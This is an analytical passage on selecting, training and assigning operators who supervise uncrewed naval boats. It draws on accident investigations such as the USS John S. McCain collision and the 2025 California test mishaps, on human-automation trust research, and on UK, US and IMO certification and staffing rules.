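Too many alarms make each one less useful. Guidance for industrial control rooms from the British Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. Six boats that each raise two alarms an hour would produce one every five minutes. A network outage could add an alarm for every boat, so the software should group these into one message. It should also keep a distinct sound for imminent danger.

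Operators make mistakes when consoles differ between vessel types, because they carry habits from one to the other. A "hold" command might keep one boat in place but another on its current course. An operator who forgets which console is in use could send the second boat straight ahead while believing it has stopped. Until the controls match, a leader should avoid assigning both types to one person in the same watch.

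Confusion over which station had control contributed to the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. With an uncrewed vessel, a control centre ashore, a support boat and a contractor's laptop may all be able to send commands. Only one should have control at a time, and every screen should show which one. At a transfer, the receiving operator should say aloud that they have control and confirm it with a small, harmless command before the other operator releases control.

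### The California tests of 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed vessel's engine started. The uncrewed vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Emergency responders recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention.

In a statement reported in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) said a preliminary investigation indicated that the unmanned vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Everyone involved stopped for a safety stand-down, and NAVWAR said it was introducing additional procedures. It did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

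In another test the following month, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit it, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and Dawn published its report as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) visually identified the stalled boat as a Corsair and the other as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, made by BlackSea Technologies.

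| Question | Officials' statements | Unnamed sources and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which vessel capsized the support boat? | An "unmanned vehicle"; NAVWAR would not confirm the type | A BlackSea vessel, according to four people who spoke to Reuters |
| Who or what sent the command? | No answer | A person, according to The Maritime Executive, which names no source for this |
| What caused the July collision? | The Navy declined to comment and the Pentagon did not respond | Software failures and human error, according to one person who spoke to Reuters |

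Reuters's source gave that explanation for both accidents and mentioned breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. Such breakdowns are plausible when one company builds the boat and another supplies the software, but the account comes from one anonymous person, and "software failures and human error" could describe most accidents with such boats.

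Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause does not establish that the software was at fault, and L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. No final official report on either accident appears to be public, so the preliminary finding about the June command remains the strongest evidence of a cause.

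That finding is enough reason to physically disconnect an uncrewed vessel's engine from its controls before anyone tows, fuels or boards it, so that no command from any source can start it. Telling operators not to touch the throttle would not prevent a software fault from starting the engine.

The July collision suggests that a fault on one boat draws people's attention to it just when the others may need to change course. The leader can name one person to stop or redirect the remaining boats before anyone begins repairs. Keeping boats 500 metres apart would also help, although a boat travelling at 30 knots covers that distance in only 32 seconds.

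### Relying on the automation

Trust calibration is how closely an operator's reliance on the automation matches its reliability. Each time the automation recommends or does something, four outcomes are possible.

| | Automation is right | Automation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator relies on it | Right reliance | Wrong reliance |
| Operator rejects it | Wrong rejection | Right rejection |

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 990 are safe and ten would cause a collision. An operator who accepts them all is right 99% of the time but prevents no collisions. A second operator rejects eight of the dangerous manoeuvres and 50 of the safe ones, which prevents eight collisions but lowers the share of correct decisions to 94.8%. Most captains would prefer the second operator, unless rejecting the safe manoeuvres was also risky. A unit that records exercises should therefore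 count how many safe and how many dangerous manoeuvres the operator accepted and rejected, instead of recording one overall score.

Rare failures are the hardest to catch because people have good reason to stop checking software that has worked for a long time. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to do flight tasks by hand while software monitored the engines for malfunctions. People whose software had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose software varied in reliability caught 82%.

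When watching the engine was their only task, people caught failures very well in both cases. This supports giving an operator fewer other duties when the automation's mistakes could be serious. Catching failures is probably harder at sea than in the experiment, because even the experiment's more reliable software missed about one malfunction in eight, while an operator may work with a good navigation system for months before it makes a dangerous mistake.

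Better automation can improve safety less than its failure rate suggests if operators catch a smaller share of the remaining failures. In an invented example, software fails once in 20 encounters and the operator catches 80% of the failures, so one encounter in 100 goes wrong. If an improved version fails once in 100 encounters but the operator catches only 30% of the failures, seven in 1,000 go wrong. The software fails one-fifth as often, but uncaught failures fall by only 30%. A leader should therefore ask for results from the operator and the automation working together.

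Experience is a slow way to learn how reliable a system is. After 100 harbour approaches without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 faultless approaches, and a software update could make the earlier approaches poor evidence of how reliable the updated system is.

### Whether explanations help

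Zhang and colleagues argue that operators will calibrate their trust better if the system shows what it is doing and why. An experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) supports this. In it, a software agent recommended plans for several uncrewed vehicles. People made better choices about when to follow the agent if it displayed its reasoning and uncertainty, and they took no longer to decide.

Other experiments found that explanations can make people trust a system too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people use an imperfect detection aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes increased their reliance on it, even when that reliance was unwarranted. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answers, whether right or wrong. Their participants judged reviews and answered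 exam questions, which are very different tasks from steering boats.

An explanation from the autonomous system is most likely to help when the operator can check it. For example, the operator can check "Turning right because the contact is crossing from the right" against the radar. "Contact hostile, 92% confidence" gives the operator nothing to compare with the camera picture, and may only make a guess look precise. Explanations also take time to read, so in an urgent encounter a short statement of the danger and the next manoeuvre is more useful than the full reasoning.

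When there is time, the operator can also decide before seeing the software's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that made people think first reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked them less. For an uncertain contact, an operator could record their own identification, then compare it with the software's label and look again if the two disagree.

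### What to know before assigning anyone

The US Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) lists what port officials may ask the owner of an uncrewed vessel. The list includes control modes, procedures for intervening and for lost communications, protection against cyber-attack, operators' training, and how vessel and operator will comply with the collision regulations. It is guidance for civilian craft and excludes government vessels on non-commercial service, so navies do not have to follow it. It is still a good start for an assigning leader, who also needs measurements:

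- How long are the delays in each direction, at the planned distance and with every vessel connected?
- How long does the vessel wait after losing contact, what does it do then, and does it treat silence as consent?
- Which dangers can the automation detect, how often did it miss them in trials, and has the software changed since?
- How many alarms does it raise in a busy hour, and how many need action?
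- Which stations can send commands, and how does someone beside the vessel disable the engine?

In some conditions, no operator could supervise the vessel as planned, however skilled or rested. If a boat cannot detect traffic and its link cannot carry a usable picture, no operator can keep a lookout for it. If it needs a correction within two seconds and the delays alone total three, no operator can steer it. The leader should then change the speed, the location or the link before choosing an operator.

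When the developers do not know how reliably the data links, controls and autonomy will work, the voyage is a trial, even if it was not ordered as one. The leader should give each vessel its own operator, keep it slow and away from other people, and station someone nearby who can stop it without the data link.

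## Selecting, training and qualifying operators

Even with a reliable communications link and clear controls, an operator's performance on a given watch depends on aptitude, learned skill, experience with the particular system, and fitness for duty that day. These factors change at very different speeds, so a weakness in each needs a different remedy.

| | How it changes | What the leader can check | Remedy for a weakness |
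|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitude, such as controlling attention | Little over several years | Test scores | A different role or person |
| Learned skill, such as applying the collision regulations | Grows with training and fades over months without practice | Results of assessed exercises | More training |
| Experience with the particular system | Grows with hours at the controls, and loses some value after an update | Logbook and a demonstration | Supervised practice |
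| Fitness on the day | Within hours | Recent sleep, illness and stress | Rest or a relief |

Collisions between crewed US warships and merchant ships illustrate the last three. When the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship in June 2017, its crew lacked general skill. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, officers knew too little about the collision regulations, and members of the watch team did not understand the basics of radar. When the *John S. McCain* collided with a merchant ship two months later, the sailors steering it did not understand their console. Fitness was a problem on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which hit a merchant ship off Egypt in February 2025. Its deck watchstanders reported sleeping two to four hours a day, far below the Navy's standard, according to Marine Corps Times' *Navy report on Truman crash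 cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors* (2025).

After an accident, investigators can determine a sailor's training and sleep history more easily than their aptitude, so the evidence on aptitude comes mainly from tests.

### A test of attention

Attention control is the ability to concentrate on what matters for a task and ignore distractions, including one's own thoughts. In *Attention Control Predicts Operational Errors in Expeditionary Robotics Warfare Operators* (2025), Schrom, Sparks and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Health Research Center, examined its link to mistakes. The 65 participants operated underwater vehicles in six mine-hunting platoons and had between two weeks and ten years of experience.

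Each operator took three tests, each with 90 seconds of scored questions. In the first, they had to name the colour in which a word appeared and ignore its meaning. In another, they had to report which way an arrow pointed and ignore which side of the screen it was on. In the third, they had to pick out arrows pointing in a given direction from among conflicting arrows. The score was the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

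The platoons then did a five-day assessment exercise. They set up a base and received missions around the clock. Each mission ran from planning a search to analysing the data the vehicle brought back. Instructors recorded 25 errors: 11 in running the vehicles, ten in planning, three in analysis and one in safety. An analysis error might be labelling a natural object as a mine, or stating a level of confidence without justifying it.

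Operators with higher attention scores had fewer recorded analysis errors. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship between scores and errors, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| Level | Correlation with analysis errors | Plausible range | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual operators | −.34 | −.55 to −.09 | 12% |
| Platoon averages | −.81 | −.98 to −.002 | 66% |

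The platoon figure is strong, but it comes from only six data points, and its plausible range runs from an almost perfect relationship to practically none. Both figures also depend on only three analysis errors, so at least three of the six platoons made none. One more error by a high-scoring platoon could have changed the result considerably.

Another weakness of the individual figure is that instructors recorded which platoon made an error but not which person. Schrom and colleagues therefore used sleep records to attribute each error to everyone in the platoon who was awake. If an analyst mislabelled a mine while an operator was repairing a boat, the error counted equally against both.

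The title of Schrom and colleagues' paper claims more than its results support. When they accounted for which platoon each person belonged to, attention control no longer had a statistically significant effect on any kind of error. Platoons differ in their leaders, experience and weather conditions, and any of these could explain why one platoon makes more mistakes than another.

Contrary to expectation, people who did better on the arrow-and-side test had more planning errors attributed to them (a correlation of .30). Schrom and colleagues had no clear explanation, but suggested that high scorers might by chance have belonged to groups that made errors. However, they attributed errors in the same way when they found the expected link with analysis, so chance could also explain that link. They compared four attention scores with four error counts, once for individuals and once for platoons,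 and chance alone would make one or two of these 32 correlations look significant.

Better evidence comes from an earlier study of trainee naval flight officers, which Schrom and colleagues cite. Attention tests explained 11.8% of the differences in preflight training results beyond what the Navy's existing selection tests explained, but only 4.3% of the differences in flight performance. Attention tests may therefore be a useful addition to selection, especially for predicting classroom results.

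Even if the individual correlation of −.34 were exactly right, it would be a weak basis for choosing between two people. Assuming both measures followed a bell curve, the higher scorer would make fewer analysis errors about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That small advantage is worth having when a navy selects hundreds of recruits, but a test score should not outweigh a trained operator's record on the job.

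Scores also vary with sleep and surroundings. The platoons took the tests amid distractions in an open boat house during the week before the exercise. To measure a stable aptitude, a unit should test rested people in a quiet room, preferably more than once.

### Mariners, aviators, gamers and technicians

Planners disagree about what experience operators should have before they join, and the choice has been expensive for uncrewed aircraft. Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, report that the US Navy required qualified pilots for some large drones, each pilot representing an investment of about $1 million. Enlisted personnel with no flying experience operated the Shadow, a smaller drone, after a ten-week course that cost about $347,000 per person.

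Pagan and colleagues, who worked for the Navy, compared expert ratings of the qualities needed by drone pilots and by student pilots of crewed aircraft. Of the 42 qualities rated important for drone pilots, 38 (90%) were also rated important for the student pilots. This overlap seems to give only limited support for choosing pilots as operators, because the highest-rated qualities for drone pilots included dependability, accountability, self-discipline and understanding spoken information, which are useful in almost any military job. The ratings also measured experts' opinions about importance rather than operators' performance.

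Hand-eye coordination, depth perception and coordinating several limbs were important for flying from a cockpit but not for operating a drone, partly because many drone operators click on a map instead of moving a stick. Whether boat operators need these abilities depends on their role. For example, they need good hand-eye coordination to steer alongside a pier with a joystick, but not to draw "Keep Out Zones".

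Accident records seem to be evidence against selecting pilots as operators. Pagan and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Williams, which found significantly more mishaps related to human factors with the Predator, a larger drone flown by qualified pilots, than with the Shadow. They suggest a possible cause is negative transfer, in which habits learned in one setting lead to mistakes in another. Pilots learn to notice changes in an aircraft through its motion and sound, but drone operators receive neither.

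The comparison cannot separate the effect of the crews from that of their aircraft. Predator pilots landed by hand using a nose camera, whereas the Shadow had an automatic landing system. Another study of the mishaps linked the Predator's to its instruments, poor sensory feedback and attention fixed on one thing, and the Shadow's to written guidance, training, overconfidence and teamwork. Better displays might have helped the Predator pilots more than replacing them, and more training might have helped the Shadow's enlisted crews.

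In a 2009 study by McKinley and others, video game players matched or outperformed pilots on several tasks, including a simulated Predator landing. Triplett's 2008 interviews suggested that frequent players learn new controls confidently and do not rely on physical cues. Neither study followed gamers through months of real operations, where patience and obeying orders matter as much as quick reactions. In the short NTNU simulations of supervising autonomous vessels, neither navigators nor gamers showed an overall advantage.

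Mariners have the advantage when traffic is the main difficulty, because they already know how to apply the collision regulations and anticipate what a fishing boat or a ferry will do next. Like pilots, though, they lose the physical cues they are used to. Technicians are more likely to recognise a failing sensor or understand a software fault, but they may have little practice in judging traffic.

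The platoons that Schrom and colleagues tested included minemen, boatswain's mates, electronics technicians and weather specialists. A similar mix would be sensible for a remote operation centre, where someone with experience at sea could supervise navigation near other ships while a sonar analyst studies the images and a technician investigates faults. When choosing a lone operator, a leader should give priority to the skill that takes longest to teach. Near heavy traffic this is probably judgement at sea, since a mariner can learn a new console in weeks, far less time than a newcomer would need to gain a mariner's experience.

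A candidate's background is only indirect evidence of skill. A leader with access to a simulator can give every candidate the same crossing encounter, lost link and sensor fault, and see who handles them well.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

The collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* on 21 August 2017 shows what can happen when leaders assign people to a console they do not understand. It is not direct evidence about remote operation, because the ship had a crew aboard, including people who could look out of the windows.

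Before dawn, the ship was approaching Singapore at about 20 knots through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed from a touch-screen console. The captain saw him struggling and ordered the lee helmsman, at the next station, to take over speed control.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:19 | The captain orders the two jobs split |
| 5:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helmsman's station by mistake, and the rudder centres itself |
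| 5:21 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering |
| 5:22:05 | The captain orders the ship to slow, and the lee helmsman slows only the port (left) propeller |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at an emergency station near the stern take control, with a left turn already set on their console |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the speeds of the two propellers |
| About 5:24 | The tanker *Alnic MC* hits the destroyer's port side |

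The steering equipment worked throughout. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to counter a current, so the ship began turning left when the rudder centred. The mismatched propellers then made the turn sharper. The tanker's bow opened a hole 28 feet across, and a sleeping compartment below the waterline probably flooded in less than a minute. Ten sailors died there and 48 others were injured. The damage to the destroyer cost over $100 million.

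About three and a half minutes passed between the unnoticed transfer and the collision. Four different sailors handled the controls in the last few minutes, and nobody in charge knew which station controlled what. The officers became so absorbed in the supposed steering failure that they lost track of the tanker. A remote operator, who cannot feel a vessel turn, would have even fewer cues for correcting the same mistake.

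Several of the sailors who had control of the steering were on loan from the cruiser *Antietam*, which had a significantly different system, and they had not received enough training to make up for the difference. The lee helmsman was one of them, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The people responsible for training these sailors did not know the system well enough either, and the senior officer in charge of training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles.

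When steering failed on the USS John S McCain, nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the second-in-command, had been properly trained to operate the console, according to the Navy's statement *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017). The console had an emergency button that would have restored control. Pressing it when the helmsman reported the problem would probably have prevented the collision, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's findings, reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*. A few minutes of practice with that button might have been more valuable to the crew than any other training.

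Equipment and instructions contributed too. The board found that the touch screens' design made mistakes more likely and that the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control. The captain had also switched the steering to a backup mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers.

Many of the people involved were exhausted. The lee helmsman had not slept the night before, and his 14 colleagues on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours in the previous day, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). Concern about fatigue also led to one of the captain's worst decisions, which was to delay calling the ship's specially qualified team for narrow and crowded waters so that the crew could rest. Three senior officers had advised against the delay. It left less skilled sailors at the controls, and the Navy concluded that the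 collision would have been unlikely if the team had been in place in time.

The two American investigations of the USS John S McCain collision assigned responsibility differently. The Navy put more weight on the captain's decisions and the crew's complacency, although it said that no single person was fully responsible. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gave the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause. Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision* reports that Singapore's investigators thought the crew had probably lacked knowledge of the steering system because of poor training and familiarisation.

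The Naval Safety Command warned that a sailor qualified on one version of a system may be unable to operate another safely. The same applies to uncrewed boats, whose software may change several times a year. The safety board recommended that helmsmen demonstrate every function of their console, including the transfer of control between all stations. Before a first watch, a borrowed operator could similarly demonstrate taking control, handing it to another station, stopping the vessel, using the emergency override and identifying which station has control. Anyone who needs prompting should practise under supervision before standing watch.

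The Navy also tightened its rules on fatigue. It now requires ships to use watch schedules that fit the body's daily rhythm and gives leaders a tool for assessing how each sailor's fatigue adds to the risk of a task. But the *Truman*'s watchstanders slept even less than the *McCain*'s bridge team had on average.

### The US Navy's robotics specialists

Until recently, the US Navy treated operating uncrewed systems as a secondary skill. It chose people from related jobs, such as helicopter crews for a helicopter drone, and gave them extra training. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2018) explains that the Navy was adding codes to personnel records so that managers could find these operators again. Such a code can show that someone once qualified, but a leader also needs to know whether they have practised since.

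GAO criticised the planning behind this system. The Navy and Marine Corps chose military operators without evaluating civilian employees or contractors, even though a 2016 study for the Pentagon had found that other combinations of personnel could be cheaper for drones. The Navy also had no clear goal about whether uncrewed systems should need fewer people than crewed ones. Marine units with one type of drone had deployed with two to three times as many people as headquarters expected. The Pentagon accepted eight of GAO's ten recommendations in full and two in part.

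CNA's *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges*, a 2021 paper from a research centre that advises the Navy, reported that in practice the personnel system generally treated sailors of the same occupation and rank as interchangeable. It matched an individual's skills to a post only when this was convenient or a high priority. The borrowed helmsmen on the *McCain* show the danger of this approach, since two people with the same job title may have learned on different consoles.

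In February 2024, the Navy created the robotics warfare specialist rating, an enlisted occupation whose members operate and maintain robotic systems and their sensors. Correll (2024), in *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*, reported that sailors from any active-duty rating could apply if they ranked from E-4 to E-9, which excludes the most junior sailors. The Navy expected most to come from units that already used uncrewed vehicles, and said the rating would initially be "small and highly selective". It planned a dedicated training course for new sailors in the 2026 financial year.

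The rating responds to one of the problems GAO described by allowing sailors to make operating these systems their main career. Specialists can build up experience over several postings instead of returning to another job. The rating does not settle whether civilians or contractors should do some of the work. The Navy has relied on contractors to operate many of its drones in the Gulf, but this does not show that it has evaluated the alternatives.

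A separate career field does not guarantee enough good operators. The Marine Corps already had one for drone operators when GAO reported, but still had shortages, low morale and poor career satisfaction. If robotics specialists spend most of their time on quiet watches with little prospect of promotion, the Navy could lose the people it has spent most on training.

On 24 September 2026, the US Navy opened a development centre for robotic and autonomous systems at a base in Virginia. *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the centre will train sailors and help prepare new systems for the fleet. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, wrote that "a prototype is not combat power" and argued that trained sailors, maintenance, networks and clear command relationships are also necessary. The centre is too new to have known results. Putting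 trainers and developers together could help solve the *McCain* problem if operators learn each new version of a console before it reaches their unit.

### The UK's remote-operator certificates

British civilian regulators instead start with mariners and add training in remote operation. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) covers uncrewed vessels less than 24 metres long and under 500 gross tonnage. Candidates must already hold a suitable certificate for working at sea. The agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) divides their training into three stages.

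| Stage | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operational course | 40 hours of instruction | Certificate for keeping a navigational watch |
| Work at a remote operation centre | 120 hours on watch over at least 15 days | Completed training record and references from the master and company |
| Management course | 40 hours of instruction | Certificate for management-level duties |

Anyone who assesses candidates at work must have worked at least 400 hours as a remote operator. Operators must also complete training specific to their company, control centre and vessel before they go on watch. This requirement is the most relevant to the *McCain*, because a general certificate does not show that someone understands a particular console.

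The minimum requirements for experience are modest. Candidates receive the first certificate after the course, before supervising a real vessel. The next stage requires at least 15 days of work, but if those days are quiet, a candidate may never have to take over in an emergency. Candidates must also take part in drills during this stage, and assessors can use these to fill the gap.

Existing guidance still applies while the agency pilots the scheme. Under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703*, operators need the same certificates as people doing equivalent jobs on crewed workboats, and only one person at a time may be designated as a vessel's master. In May 2026, the agency recognised a course in Plymouth against this guidance, according to Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026).

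Neither scheme fully meets a naval leader's needs. The British certificates are evidence of seamanship but do not cover weapons, enemy interference or operating several vessels in combat. The American rating is broader, but holding it does not show how well a sailor can judge traffic. There appears to be no published comparison of the operators that the two schemes produce. A navy could combine them by requiring a watchkeeping qualification for anyone who supervises navigation, and separate qualifications for sensors and weapons.

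### How skills fade

People lose skills they do not use. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled studies of how well people retain trained skills and found that average performance fell by about 0.1 standard deviations within a day and by 1.4 after more than a year without practice. Thinking skills faded more than physical ones, and accuracy faded more than speed.

A study of airline pilots found a similar pattern. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control remained mostly sound, even if they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

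If this holds for boats, an operator who steers smoothly in a refresher exercise may still have lost the ability to diagnose a fault. The exercise should include a misleading position, a frozen picture or an unannounced change of mode. Good automation makes this practice more important because operators have fewer chances to intervene. Taking manual control in peacetime, as Tate and Cooke suggest, would help with steering, but operators need simulated failures to practise diagnosis.

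An operator is "current" if they have practised recently enough to work without supervision. Under the British scheme, remote operators keep their certificates valid by working at least 400 hours over 50 days within five years and taking a refresher course. This averages 80 hours a year, but the hours need not be spread out. An operator could work 50 eight-hour days in the first few months, then none for more than four years before the refresher. Operators who do not meet the requirement can seek recertification if they have worked 300 hours over 40 days in the previous five years.

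Hours are also a poor measure of what an operator has practised. If a vessel needs an emergency takeover once in every 200 hours of supervision, an operator who supervises it for 80 hours a year will perform one every two and a half years on average. Aviation rules often count events instead. In the United States, for example, private pilots must generally have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers.

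A naval unit could record when each operator last had to take over from the automation without warning, dealt with a lost link, transferred control and brought a vessel alongside. Operators can do most of these tasks in a simulator, provided it runs the same software as the real console.

How often operators need to practice depends on the task, and a unit can find the right interval by testing people at different times after training. Suppose 19 of 20 operators handle a lost link correctly after one month, 18 after three months, and only 12 after six. Practice every three months would then be reasonable for that task. The unit should repeat the test with different operators, because the first group will have had extra practice from the earlier rounds.

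Software updates can make even recent practice out of date. CNA expected changing technology to require almost constant training, which would make skill fade more serious. Retraining everyone after every small software correction would waste time, so the unit needs a rule for what each kind of change requires. A new colour on the chart may need only a note at handover. A change to the stop command, the control modes or the vessel's behaviour after losing contact should require each operator to demonstrate competence again.

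Operators who fail a check should be able to keep watch beside a colleague whose qualification is current until they pass. If failing leads to punishment or ends a career, operators will have a reason to hide their weaknesses, and instructors may hesitate to record them.

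## Weighing the factors in one assignment decision

Sleep, practice, the data link and the number of vessels each have their own test, but a leader has to fill a night watch from the people available, who may all fall short in different ways. For example, an operator who has practised every kind of takeover this month may also have been awake since dawn.

### What can veto an assignment

Four conditions must hold before anyone takes the watch.

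| Condition | Why other strengths cannot replace it | What the leader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A skilled operator who may not stop the vessel does not control it | Who commands, and what the operator may do without asking |
| Qualification | A rested operator may still not know how to take control on this console | A demonstration on the current software |
| Rest | Experience does not prevent lapses of attention | Recent sleep, and hours awake by the end of the watch |
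| Time to intervene | Nobody can prevent a collision that happens before they understand the alarm | The slowest measured response against the vessel's deadline |

The leader can trade off the other main factors against each other: the number of vessels, the length of the watch, the use of a second operator, and the operating envelope. Adjusting these factors is also how the leader meets the four conditions. For example, a shorter watch can end before the operator has been awake too long, and an operator with fewer vessels responds sooner when one of them needs help.

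A good average across the factors is not enough, because one weak factor can make failure likely. Suppose handling an emergency requires four things to go right, each with an independent 95% chance. All four go right 81% of the time. If one of the chances drops to 30%, the average is still 79%, but all four go right only 26% of the time.

Improving one condition can also worsen another. A second operator reduces the workload but may lose sleep to do it. Slowing a boat from 18 knots to five gives its operator more time to react to fixed hazards but lengthens a six-mile crossing from 20 minutes to 72. The captain of the *John S. McCain* made a similar trade when he let his specially qualified team rest.

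Rest and qualification are matters of degree, so the unit should set limits for both before it needs them. A leader who has to set a limit while a commander is waiting for boats will be tempted to choose one that the available operator can meet.

### The UK's list for remote workboats

MGN 703, which the Maritime and Coastguard Agency published in October 2024 for owners of remotely operated workboats, appears to be the fullest official list of factors to consider. Owners start with the tasks, including responding to emergencies and monitoring the connection to the vessel, and then work out how many people those tasks need. The table groups the main points and adds a question a naval leader could ask about each.

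| Subject | What owners should consider | Question for a naval leader |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Each operator's role and the type of operation | Who watches the traffic while someone works the sensors? |
| Experience | Qualifications and time spent operating vessels, including remotely | Has this person handled traffic like this before? |
| Familiarisation | Training on the particular centre and vessel | Has the software changed since? |
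| Emergencies | The fewest operators who can cope in all conditions | If one boat catches fire, who takes the others? |
| Area | The category of waters, and a common working language | Can the operator talk to local traffic? |
| Lighting | Light at the vessel and at the control position | Can the cameras pick out an unlit boat? |
| Rest | Shifts and breaks that prevent fatigue, including screen fatigue | When did this person last sleep properly? |
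| Handover | Overlapping watches, with changes timed to avoid disrupting navigation | Where will the boats be at the change of watch? |
| Workload | Sharing out tasks so that nobody has too many | How busy will the worst hour be? |

Emergencies are the most demanding factor because staffing has to be set for the worst hour. One person may manage three boats on a quiet night, but a fire on one will take all of that person's attention and leave the other two without an operator.

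The guidance on rest makes both the vessel's master and the operator responsible for checking that the operator is fit. This is sensible because the operator knows how they slept and the master can change the schedule, but each may assume the other has checked. The guidance also recommends breaks with fresh air and natural light. At night, a navy can still let operators leave a dark control room for ten minutes.

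If staffing falls below the minimum in exceptional circumstances, the vessel should enter a safe state, as it would after an engine failure, until enough people are available. If an operator's relief does not arrive, the boat stops work so the tired operator does not have to carry on for another four hours. The leader must know where each boat can go, because holding position in a shipping lane is not a safe state.

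The master should also keep reassessing the staffing during the voyage, and nobody may stop the master from making a decision necessary for safety of life. A navy cannot adopt that last rule in full, since commanders sometimes order people into danger. It can still let operators act without asking permission to stop a boat that is about to hit someone.

MGN 703 sets no maximum number of vessels per operator and no minimum time for a takeover. It tells owners to prevent excessive workloads without defining "excessive". A leader therefore has to supplement it with the unit's own measurements of utilisation and takeover times.

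### American and international rules

Under the US Coast Guard instruction of June 2026, port officials may restrict an operation until they have evaluated its risks, and they may ask for an after-hours contact and evidence of operators' training. The instruction's list of topics omits rest, workload and the number of vessels per operator, so a company could answer every question well and still leave one exhausted person in charge of ten vessels.

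NOAA's manual for its own uncrewed craft, completed in March 2025, is stronger on experience. Under it, operators need experience with the particular craft and the conditions they will meet. They should begin in benign conditions with an expert watching and take on harder work in steps. The manual also requires trained operators to monitor a surface craft's collision avoidance continuously whenever it is not ashore or tied up. This would rule out the 20-minute checks that NOAA described after the Lake Erie collision seven months earlier. Like the Coast Guard's instruction, the manual leaves out fatigue and workload.

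The international code for autonomous cargo ships, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), deals best with the handling of several vessels at once. A control centre needs a separate staffing document for each ship and, if it has several ships, an approved plan for sharing out the watches. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the approval. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. They should also always be ready to take over from the automation, but no one can do this for two ships that need help at once. The code addresses this by letting an operator pass one ship's alerts to another desk and by having dedicated people take control of a ship in an emergency.

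The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a working group was due in December 2026 to start planning a trial period. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

None of these four documents binds warships. The international code excludes warships and naval auxiliaries, and the Coast Guard's instruction excludes government vessels that are not in commercial service. NOAA's manual covers NOAA's own work, and MGN 703 covers vessels certified under the UK's workboat code. Warships must still follow the collision regulations and their own navy's orders, and a navy can choose to adopt any of the civilian rules.

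Military guidance would have to add to the civilian rules, because those rules assume that other vessels want to avoid a collision. The international code does cover intruders, cyber-attacks and physical attacks on a ship, but mainly as reasons to raise an alarm, isolate the affected systems or enter a fallback state. If the fallback is to stop, a boat under fire may be worse off. NOAA wants its craft to be brightly coloured and to broadcast their position, which would also help an enemy find them. None of the documents explains who may authorise force or how an operator should identify a target. A naval leader needs orders on all of these matters before assigning an operator.

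### A hypothetical night in a strait

In this invented case, a commander wants three unarmed patrol boats to watch a busy strait from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. The boats would cross the shipping lanes at 18 knots. Their satellite link freezes several times an hour, for up to 40 seconds. If it fails for more than a minute, the boats stop where they are.

Two people are available, a veteran and a newcomer. The veteran has 600 hours on this console but got up at 5 a.m. and has slept five hours a night for three nights. The newcomer slept until 2 p.m. and has stood watches on a frigate's bridge for three years, but learned to operate uncrewed boats on a different console.

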